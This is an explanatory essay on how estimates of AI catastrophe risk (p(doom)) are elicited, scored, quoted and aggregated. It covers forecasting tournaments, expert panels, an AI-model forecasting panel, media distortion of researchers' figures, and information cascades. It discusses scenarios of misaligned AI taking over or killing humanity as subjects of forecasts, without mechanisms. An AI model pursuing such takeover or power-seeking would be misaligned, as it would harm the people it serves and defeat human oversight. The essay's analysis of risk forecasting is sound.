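If a ticket pays $1 in ten years and the interest rate is 5%, a trader who sees no risk of catastrophe would pay 61 cents for it, and one who sees a 10% risk would pay 55. But a trader who sees no risk and can earn 6% elsewhere would pay only 56. A one-point difference in the interest rate therefore lowers the price almost as much as a 10% chance of catastrophe. The problem is far worse for a ticket that pays in 2100.

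People who expect doom might want to sell the survival ticket because they would get money now and expect never to repay it. But an exchange would normally make them deposit the full dollar as a guarantee, and they couldn't spend that deposit before the world ended. Without the deposit, the ticket is a loan, so its price also depends on whether the buyer trusts the seller. Markets on smaller disasters are easier to interpret because some people would survive to collect, but traders might still doubt that the exchange would exist afterwards or that money would be worth much.

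### Rewarding people for predicting one another

For dates after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave their own probability and also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say. The institute rewarded those whose predictions came closest. It could therefore score in 2022 a forecast for 2100, because the others' answers were already available.

In a simple version of the rule, a forecaster who predicts that another group's median will be *g*, when it turns out to be *m*, receives a penalty of

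$$(g-m)^2$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 4%, and the other group has read an important study that she hasn't seen. She thinks the study is equally likely to bring a sensible person's estimate down to 1% or up to 7%, and she trusts the group to reason well and answer honestly. If she predicts that the group's estimate will be 4%, her penalty is 9 in either case. If she predicts 1%, it is 0 or 36, an average of 18, so her best prediction is her own estimate. The rule rewards honesty whenever a forecaster expects the other group to know everything she knows, to reason as she would and to report what it believes.

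Reciprocal scoring stops encouraging a forecaster to report her own estimate if she knows something the others don't. Suppose she is an AI researcher whose unpublished results have raised her estimate to 10%, and she expects a group of superforecasters who haven't seen them to say 2%. If she is right about the group, she receives a penalty of 64 for answering 10% and no penalty for answering 2%. The scoring then discourages her from reporting the kind of knowledge that an organiser would recruit an expert to provide.

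The rule can also sustain a false consensus. If everyone has heard that the risk is 5% and expects everyone else to answer 5%, each person does best by answering 5%, even if they all privately believe 1%. The same is true of any other sufficiently well-known number. Discussion between the groups makes honest answers more likely because it spreads what people know, but it also shows them what the others will say.

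The XPT reduced this danger by asking for people's own forecasts separately. The researcher in the example could give 10% as her own view and 2% as her prediction of the superforecasters' median. But her reward depended on her predictions of other people, so a careless forecast of her own for 2100 would not directly reduce it. She would still have a reason to study the arguments, since that should help her predict what others would conclude.

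### Whether good predictors of people are good predictors of risk

Among both superforecasters and AI experts, those who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower probabilities of disaster. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

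People who do well at reciprocal scoring may give lower estimates because they have better judgement. Hadshar cites evidence that success at reciprocal scoring correlates with accuracy on short-range questions. If it also correlates with accuracy about 2100, the lower estimates deserve more weight, but nobody knows whether it does. Forecasters with good short-range records don't always forecast AI well, even a few years ahead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did.

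The scores may instead reflect how well people knew one another. Superforecasters did better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have learned how their colleagues think without gaining any special insight into the future.

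That can't explain why the better-scoring experts gave lower estimates, though the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The pattern could also arise if people tend to assume that others think as they do. Most XPT forecasters gave low probabilities, so a person who made that assumption would generally score better if their own estimate was also low. In that case forecasters would score well for having typical views, and a lone forecaster who was right about a high risk would score badly.

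### The Samotsvety forecasters

Forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates. Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters, most of whom earned their places through strong results on public forecasting platforms. In 2022, eleven of them estimated the probability that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. Their combined estimate was 25%, and individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

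The group combined the answers by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. If two answers were 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and 50% (odds of 1 to 1), the geometric mean of the odds would be 1 to 3, or 25%, whereas an ordinary average would be 30%. This method doesn't explain the high result, because a few very high answers usually raise it less than they would raise an ordinary average.

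Samotsvety's estimate of 25% is about 12 times the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, but the two groups answered different questions. Samotsvety's was about an AI takeover, which could happen without killing a tenth of humanity, the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe. Samotsvety's forecasters also had to assume that no other catastrophe would happen before the highly capable APS systems in Carlsmith's argument arrived.

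Samotsvety also gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. The definition of AGI was almost the same as in the survey after the XPT, where superforecasters gave 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% for extinction by 2200. Samotsvety's question had no deadline for the catastrophe, and it included disasters that people survive. Those differences explain the whole gap with the 2200 figure only if about 35 of Samotsvety's 38 percentage points come from disasters that people survive or from extinction after 2200. It is possible that the group believed this, but it would be surprising.

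Selection probably matters too. Some members joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism. The five who hadn't been highly engaged in the movement before joining gave 14% for takeover by 2100, compared with 25% for all eleven. They gave 23% for existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Both estimates were lower than the full group's, but still many times higher than those of the XPT superforecasters. Five is a small sample, and these members could have absorbed their colleagues' views after they joined.

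Most of the group had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report, and members had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. One of the founders expected them to be very sceptical, but almost all gave at least a 5% probability to disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070. This may be because good forecasters took the time to study the argument, but it may also be because colleagues read the same document and discussed it together. Familiarity with Carlsmith's premises doesn't always lead to a high estimate, since the superforecasters whom Good Judgment asked about them gave a median of 1% by 2070.

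The founder trusted Samotsvety's forecasts more than those of superforecasters as a group, though he admitted he was biased. He trusted a few individuals even more, including Carlsmith, because they had good judgement and had spent far longer on the question. A superforecaster who commented on the results agreed that superforecasters don't always try as hard as they could, because they have little incentive to research every question deeply. The founder gave little weight to Metaculus for a similar reason: he thought it encouraged shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of those who forecast AI there had done as much work as reading Carlsmith's report.

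### From a tournament to a standing panel

The XPT stopped taking forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. LEAP, the standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, avoids the problem of a single closing date by surveying its members every month. It can also repeat a question to see whether opinions have changed. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the first repeat, of a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040.

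LEAP also recruits differently. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which describes the first three waves, its 339 experts are people policymakers might consult, such as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in those waves. Most of the panel's superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of the IARPA tournament.

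LEAP's experts and superforecasters usually agree about how fast AI will advance. Where they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress. But forecasters can give similar numbers for very different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes some forecasters who attribute the data centre boom to a financial bubble, and others who expect AI agents to greatly increase companies' revenue without a larger workforce.

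In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, LEAP asked about the same kind of catastrophe as the XPT. Experts answered separately for a scenario of slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a scenario of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' medians without a scenario.

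| Assumption about AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The middle row gives the overall risk directly, so readers don't have to combine the two scenarios using the panel's disputed forecast of its own vote. Rapid progress multiplies the experts' median by about 12 for 2030 and by five for the later dates, including 2100, even though the scenarios describe only the next few years. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

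The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the risk from AI with the risk of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some of those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every possible route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Part of the risk they attributed to AI may therefore be the risk of war or disease. Others thought the main dangers that don't involve AI were still substantial.

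### Whether the gap persists

The LEAP experts' medians are 2% for 2050 and 5% for 2100, lower than the 5% and 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022. The XPT figures came from about 30 AI specialists in a tournament that drew heavily on effective altruists, whereas LEAP has a much larger panel that includes economists and policy specialists. This change in who answered could easily account for the whole fall, and could even hide a rise in concern among people of either type.

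Superforecasters no longer look consistently less worried than experts. Their median probability for LEAP's 50-deaths-or-$100-billion event was 70%, and the experts' was 62%. Both groups gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But the XPT groups disagreed about events that kill hundreds of millions of people or more, and that disagreement may persist despite agreement about smaller harms.

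The superforecasters' median that Robins used was a 0.88% chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The LEAP experts' 2% is a little over twice as high, while in the XPT the AI experts' median for the same deadline was nearly seven times the superforecasters'. If these figures are comparable, the gap between experts and superforecasters has narrowed considerably but hasn't closed. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the lower expert median, since 0.88% is slightly above the 0.73% that superforecasters gave in 2022. The narrowing therefore looks more like a result of choosing different experts than of the two groups persuading each other.

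### A panel of AI models

In September 2026 the institute added a panel of four leading AI models, the Automated AI Risk Outlook that Harford wrote about, which reports their median forecast. At launch, the median probability of an AI catastrophe on the XPT's scale was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are more than twice the LEAP experts' medians. The models' individual forecasts also differed, with Anthropic's Opus 5 at 1.5% for 2050 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 7.5%.

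The institute takes these forecasts seriously because in July an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. Such a benchmark can only use questions whose answers become known, so it can't test forecasts of extinction any better than the superforecasters' own records can. But models don't tire, so it is practical to ask them about many outcomes and deadlines. The panel repeats its forecasts every week, so the numbers change, and by October Harford was reporting less than 5% for 2050.

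The models' forecasts may also depend on the human ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches and reads the results before giving a probability. A search for the risk of an AI catastrophe is likely to turn up the XPT, LEAP and the best-known figures from researchers and executives. If the models rely on those, their median is partly a summary of earlier estimates.

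## How public statements are collected and repeated

A search for estimates of AI risk turns up many remarks that other people have shortened, listed and requoted. Evan Hubinger's estimate is a recent example whose origin is clear. On 8 September 2026 he replied on X to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", without giving a probability.

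Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* includes most of Hubinger's reply. He agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which he thought could arise from AI systems improving themselves. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

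Hubinger's estimate is fairly complete for a p(doom) estimate. The event is the death of all humans, and the deadline is about September 2036. He gave only a minimum probability, so he could have meant 11% or 60%. The estimate is his personal view, although he wrote "we" in the sentence before it.

### What the coverage changed

Coxon's thread drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and news outlets quickly reported Hubinger's reply, some keeping its claim intact. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) includes the 10% minimum in its headline, and the BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) includes both the minimum and the deadline.

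Others made small changes. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) presents the minimum as an estimate, and its summary adds "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger hadn't stated. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in its first paragraph but "within the decade" just above it. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) attributes the estimate to a former employee, apparently confusing Hubinger with Coxon. The mistake matters because Hubinger still led alignment science at the company.

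Many outlets combined two of Hubinger's sentences and reported a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone. Taken literally, that means a 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will.

The largest change came a week later, when Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restated his claim as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". Perhaps Shendruk read "the next decade" as the current calendar decade, or remembered Coxon's deadline. If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10% over the decade and the same every year, it would be about 4% by the end of 2030, so the restated forecast more than doubles the probability for that date. Shendruk's main argument, that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", doesn't depend on the date. But anyone who learned of the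 estimate from this commentary could wrongly conclude in 2031 that Hubinger's deadline had passed.

The estimate also reached readers without its original context. Axios suggested that people inside an AI company can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Some people dismissed the post as a blunder or as marketing. Axios answered that influential figures had said similar things for years, and cited Hinton, Musk and Amodei, although Amodei's number was for a different event.

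### Amodei's 10–25%

Amodei gave this range for a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" on The Logan Bartlett Show on 6 October 2023. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) and Newcomer printed the remark that month. Three months earlier, Fortune (2023) had quoted him as putting the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%".

Neither remark mentions extinction or a deadline. In the October interview, Amodei then gave a 75–90% chance that "everything goes fine". The two ranges add up to 100%, so they exclude a future where AI does serious damage without causing a catastrophe. He was probably dividing the future roughly into good and bad rather than estimating the chance of a precisely defined event.

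NewsBusters quoted him accurately, but its headline gave AI a "One-in-Four Chance of Destroying Humans". The headline included only the top of his range and changed "catastrophe" to extinction.

In September 2025 an interviewer at an Axios conference asked Amodei for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. It reports that he had given 25% before, but doesn't mention the lower end of his range. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* describes the bad outcome as a "society-ending disaster". Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* links the 25% figure to job losses and security risks.

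Amodei's phrase was vague enough to allow all of these readings. He may have raised his estimate since 2023, or he may have picked the top of his old range for a live audience. In September 2026 Axios published 25% in its article about the extinction debate and 10–25% in Scribner's explainer.

### Christiano's separate probabilities

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, tried to prevent this kind of confusion. People had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast, so in April 2023 he published separate probabilities for several things people might mean by a very bad outcome. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

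| Outcome | Probability | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that people build, 7% from smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from the other deaths, 15% from other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

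By these numbers, most people would survive about half of AI takeovers. Christiano told readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures", because he might say 33% one day, 50% the next and 66% on another. Only the 15% estimate was at all related to his job, and he didn't recommend deferring to that one either.

A list with one number per person can't show separate probabilities for different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46% without stating the event beside the number, though the same appendix includes a diagram of his views. Wikipedia's table gives 50% and cites a May 2023 Independent article headlined "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". A footnote to the table separates the outcomes, but it gives his 20% as the chance of human extinction, when Christiano meant the death of more than half of humanity.

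Rounding 46% to 50% does no harm, given how imprecise Christiano considered his numbers. But repeating the number without saying which event it refers to is misleading, because a reader who takes p(doom) to mean extinction will think he gave extinction more than twice the probability he gave for most people dying.

Listing a single number for each person also distorts comparisons between them. In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. In such a list, Christiano looks four times as worried as Buterin. But Christiano's 20% for most people dying is only about twice Buterin's 9% for extinction. Even that comparison is rough, because the deadlines differ and some people could survive the disaster Christiano had in mind.

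### How the public lists work

Scribner's explainer links to PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, and Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* refers readers to both this list and Wikipedia's. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, ranks the estimates but warns that they are hard to compare because people define doom differently and often don't give a time frame. Each percentage links to its source, but the entries have no dates and PauseAI doesn't explain how it chose them.

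As of May 2026, PauseAI's list included executives, researchers, bloggers and the group's founder, along with survey averages, one of which PauseAI marked as possibly flawed. For machine-learning researchers, it gave the mean estimate and put the lower medians in a note. PauseAI placed physical dangers among the entries for comparison, such as a gunshot wound to the chest, one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and a year of weekly BASE jumping. These comparisons make the percentages vivid, but they give the chance that one person dies rather than the chance of a catastrophe.

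PauseAI has changed the Hinton entry in its list at least twice. In one early version, it described his number as the chance of extinction within 30 years if AI goes unregulated. In a later one, it described the number as the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, with no mention of regulation. By May 2026, PauseAI reported that he had recently said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes and had earlier mentioned 10%. Some of these edits may follow new remarks by Hinton, but without dates a reader can't tell whether he changed his mind or somebody reworded the note.

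Other entries lost information too. PauseAI once noted that Buterin's number was specifically for an AI takeover, and that Christiano's risks reached 50% only once AI is at human level, but both notes later disappeared. The May 2026 list also contained outdated jobs, with LeCun still at Meta and Lina Khan still head of the Federal Trade Commission.

Wikipedia's table is more careful. By early November 2026 it had 39 entries, 30 of them dated, and its footnotes often explain what an estimate covers. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, is listed at 5–50% "depending on the definition of doom". Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, is listed at 50%, on the assumption that someone creates superintelligence. Anyone who copies only the percentages loses these details.

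The dates can also mislead. Amodei's entry combines the range from 2023 with the date of his 2025 remark. The entry for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives 5–50% and the date 23 May 2025, which is when a Wikipedia editor looked up the estimate. It comes from an interview published on LessWrong in May 2011.

A person usually needs to have stated a number in public to appear in Wikipedia's table. Coxon's warning reached far more people than most of the entries did, but he isn't listed because he gave no probability. In June 2025 the podcast host Lex Fridman discussed p(doom) with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but declined to quantify it, while Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10%. The table includes Fridman but not Pichai. For a few people who avoided numbers, it converts their words into figures. Sam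 Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the risk as "big enough to take seriously" and is listed at ">0%".

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such probabilities have no basis, are missing from both lists. So are nearly all of the 2,778 researchers who answered Grace's 2023 survey. Most have presumably never been asked for their p(doom) in an interview, and someone with an unremarkable estimate has little reason to announce it. Wikipedia's table includes a live streamer, two technology journalists and four people who gave their numbers on Doom Debates. Thirteen of its 39 entries are at 50% or higher. In Grace's survey, only about one respondent in ten gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The questions differ, but a reader who took the table for a sample of expert opinion would greatly overestimate how common very high numbers are.

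Some lists record more of what people said than others. AI Impacts maintains a table with the event, year and source of each estimate. It lists the philosopher Toby Ord twice because he answered two different questions in 2020. He gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance of humanity failing to survive and stay in charge of its future, assuming people create something more intelligent than themselves this century. Wikipedia lists him only once, at 10%.

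### Listed numbers in research papers

Researchers also take numbers from these lists. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first posted in 2025, ask how much society should pay to reduce the risk from AI that can do all economically valuable work. They divide the risk into four probabilities: that such AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare (*p*₃), and, if its goals are good at first, that nobody can correct them when they later prove wrong (*p*₄). Then

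$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

In 2025, two economists took well-known people's estimates from a list kept by PauseAI and, for each estimate, chose four values that together roughly reproduce it. For Hinton, they started from 50% and chose 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, which combine to give 48%. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also from 2025, cites PauseAI and Wikipedia but gives Hinton's estimate as 10–20%.

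Both numbers have some basis in Hinton's statements, since his independent impression is above 50% and his all-things-considered estimate is 10–20%. But PauseAI's note ties "50-50" to good outcomes, and its French branch, Pause IA, states explicitly in its *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* that 50% was his estimate of the chance of a favourable outcome. The other 50% covers all remaining outcomes, and extinction may be only part of that. Growiec and Prettner write that p(doom) typically refers to extinction within this century.

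For the same formula to give 15% instead, with the other values unchanged, the probability of a takeover would have to fall from 90% to about 28%. AI would then probably never take over in the scenario labelled with Hinton's name.

| Person | What the person said | *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% after weighing other people's views, above 50% before | 10–20% | 50% |
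| Christiano | 46% for a ruined future, 20% for most people dying | 46% | About 50% |
| Holden Karnofsky | Little sympathy for anyone who puts a takeover below 10% or above 90% | 50% | No estimate |
| LeCun | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out | Below 0.01% | "A confident 0%" in the text, below 0.01% in a table |
| Altman | Big enough to take seriously | No estimate | Among executives at about 10–25% |

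In 2022, while discussing a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon, Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, commented on how confident anyone should be. Wikipedia records his remark as a p(doom) of 10–90%, and the 50% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* looks like the midpoint of that range. LeCun's number seems to have a similar history, in which somebody turned a comparison into a percentage and Growiec and Prettner then rounded it to zero.

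These problems barely weaken the economists' main result, that even a small probability of extinction would justify large spending on safety. The economists call their four values illustrations and ask readers not to attribute them to the people named. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had asked experts for the separate probabilities. But Carlsmith, his reviewers and a group of superforecasters had already published estimates for a similar chain of steps, and those would have been a better starting point than a campaign group's list.

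Wikipedia's article on p(doom) now cites Growiec and Prettner's paper for its economics, not for anyone's estimate, so the citation isn't circular. But a reader could easily find Hinton's or Amodei's estimate on a campaign site, in an encyclopedia, in a news story and in an academic paper, and think that four independent sources agree.

### Counting one remark many times

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger from AI is serious, which is odds of 1 to 19. She believes that someone in Hubinger's position is twice as likely to post such a warning if the danger is serious as if it isn't. His post should double her odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%. If she then reads four news reports about the post and doubles her odds for each of them, she ends up at

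$$\frac{1}{19} \times 2^5 = \frac{32}{19}$$

or about 63%. That is a mistake, because journalists would have reported the post whether or not Hubinger was right. Once she knows about it, another report of it shouldn't change her odds at all.

When more than one outlet repeats a remark, the repetition is evidence that the person made it, but not further evidence about AI. For example, NewsBusters and Newcomer printed the same words from Amodei in October 2023, which makes a misquotation less likely, provided that neither copied the other.

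Repetition also distorts averages. If five articles repeat Amodei's 25% and a sixth quotes a researcher who says 1%, the mean of the six figures is 21%, but the mean of the two people's estimates is 13%. Amodei's statements of July 2023, October 2023 and September 2025 should likewise count as one person's opinion. An average should include only the latest, which may reflect something he learned after making the earlier ones.

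## Whether people copy one another's estimates

Even a list that counts each person once can exaggerate the support for a number, because the people on it read and listen to one another. In July 2023 an interviewer suggested a p(doom) of more than 10% and less than 90% to Jan Leike, who was helping to lead alignment research at OpenAI at the time. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Leike as replying, "That's probably the range I would give too." Wikipedia's table now gives his estimate as 10–90%.

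Leike may have looked at the same evidence as the interviewer and reached the same range. He may instead have had no firm view and adopted the interviewer's as his own belief because he trusted it, which would be deference. Or he may have kept a different number in mind but found it easier to agree, which would be herding. The table entry is the same in all three cases, but only the first adds another person's judgement of the evidence, and any mistakes in that evidence would affect both judgements.

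### How a cascade starts

A group can reach a badly wrong conclusion even if everyone in it defers sensibly to the others. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described how this happens when people speak in turn.

Suppose the risk from AI is either high or low, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each researcher has a separate piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each announces only "high" or "low".

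1. Ana's evidence points to high, so she says "high".
2. Ben's evidence also points to high, and he says so. Anyone listening can work out what both of them saw. The odds in favour of high are now (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%.
3. Chloe's evidence points to low. On its own it would make her say "low", but it only reduces the odds to 2.3 to 1, which still leaves a 70% chance that the risk is high. She says "high".
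4. Dev knows that Chloe would have said "high" whatever her evidence showed, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was and says "high" too, as does everyone after him.

A hundred researchers could agree in this way on the strength of Ana's and Ben's evidence, even if the other 98 all had evidence pointing to low. Nobody has reasoned badly. If Ana and Ben had disagreed, their statements would have cancelled out and Chloe would have started afresh, so the group settles on whichever answer two people in such a pair first agree on. The chance that they are wrong is

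$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.7^2} \approx 15.5\%$$

If all hundred had written down their own conclusions before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost never be wrong.

In laboratory experiments, people sometimes follow earlier guesses against their own evidence, but less often than they should if they want to guess correctly. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Anderson and Holt had students guess in turn which of two urns a ball came from. Each student saw one private draw and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds where the earlier guesses made one possible. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments and found that people generally went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was misleading exceeded 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

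A p(doom) should be less likely to start a cascade than a one-word verdict, because a probability reveals more. If the researchers had announced exact probabilities, Ana would have said 70%, Ben 84% and Chloe 70%, and Dev could have inferred from the drop that Chloe's evidence pointed the other way. But Dev would need to know whose estimates Chloe had heard and how far she had adjusted for them, which people who publish a p(doom) seldom explain. Rounding also hides information, since someone whose own research moves her from 11% to 9% will probably still say 10%.

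### Counting opinions twice

Deference also distorts averages, even when people don't give their estimates one after another. Suppose a researcher's independent impression is 50% and her four colleagues' impressions are 5% each. Out of modesty she publishes the average of the five, 14%, while her colleagues publish their own impressions. Anyone who averages the published numbers then gets 6.8%, because her colleagues' opinions count once in their own estimates and again in hers.

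Deference to a prominent person gives her opinion more weight in the average. Suppose she thinks the risk is 50% and her four colleagues each think it is 5%, for an average of 14%. If she publishes her estimate and each colleague moves halfway towards it, to 27.5%, the average rises to 32% and her opinion has 60% of the weight instead of 20%. If all five instead publish the group's original average, the mean stays at 14%, but a reader sees five identical numbers and can't tell that one person thinks the risk is ten times as high as the others do.

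Averaging published estimates can easily count the same forecast twice. Liam Robins's estimate of 17.42%, for example, already gives 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.88%. A reader who wanted a balanced view might average the two numbers and get 9.15%, unintentionally giving the superforecasters 80% of the weight.

An all-things-considered estimate is the right one for a person to act on, but someone combining people's estimates needs their independent impressions.

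### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton gave his two estimates, above 50% and 10–20%, in a single answer during a question-and-answer session that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published on 27 June 2024. After giving the higher one, he added, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He said the lower one "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

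This looks like deference, and the second remark supports that reading. If Hinton treats his friends' lower estimates as a sign that he may have missed something, then 10–20% is what he believes after taking them into account. But it could also be herding, because "I don't say that" could mean that he still believes the risk is above 50% and doesn't like to say so to people who disagree. He may never have distinguished between the two himself.

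Either way, the adjustment is large. If the people he had in mind gave an average of 5%, he would have to give their opinion 78% of the weight to get from 50% to 15% by averaging. That is a lot of deference from someone who knows the subject as well as he does.

Later sources have quoted the two halves of the answer separately. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the "more than 50 percent" half, which it correctly labels as his personal estimate. Axios, covering the reaction to Hubinger's post, gave only the 10–20%. A reader who sees the two numbers in different places could easily assume that Hinton changed his mind.

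JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* (2026) mistakes two estimates that Hinton gave together in June 2024 for a revision. It describes him as starting from roughly 50% in 2023 and "recalibrating" to 10–20% eighteen months later, calls the shift "telling", and suggests he thinks the field is responding to the warnings. That explanation also doesn't fit what he said in the July 2025 interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), which was that things were probably getting worse because regulation was coming too slowly, and that very little was being done about the existential threat.

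Hinton's public figure has been fairly steady since he began giving one. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* records that in March 2023, when a CBS interviewer asked for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent". He later gave 10%. In December 2024 a BBC presenter asked whether he had changed his analysis, and he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." The Guardian reported this in *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (Milmo, 2024). The headline is a fair description of the numbers, but not of what Hinton said about them. In July 2025 he accepted an interviewer's summary of his view as 20% within 20 years, "more or less", and added that such numbers were "all just gut feelings".

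Hinton has had to defend the lower figure, which already allows for the views of people less worried than he is. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's 10–20% was "not grounded on science" and that all his predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing.

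To find out whether Hinton has changed his mind, an interviewer would have to ask again for his independent impression and compare it with the one from 2024. Another answer of 10–20% wouldn't be enough, because that figure blends his own estimate with his friends' and could stay the same if his rose while theirs fell.

### The argument over deference

Effective altruists and rationalists have argued for years about how much to defer to other people's judgment. In 2017 Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, published *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. He argued that people should generally adopt the balance of expert opinion and give their own view no more weight than that of anyone equally well informed. Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. He argued that experts often have poor incentives, so a careful outsider can sometimes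 do better than they do, and that habitual modesty stops people from learning when they can.

Deferring to experts on p(doom) is hard because people first have to decide who the experts are. AI experts, superforecasters and people who work on existential risk give very different estimates, and people's choice among these groups is likely to reflect what they already thought about AI.

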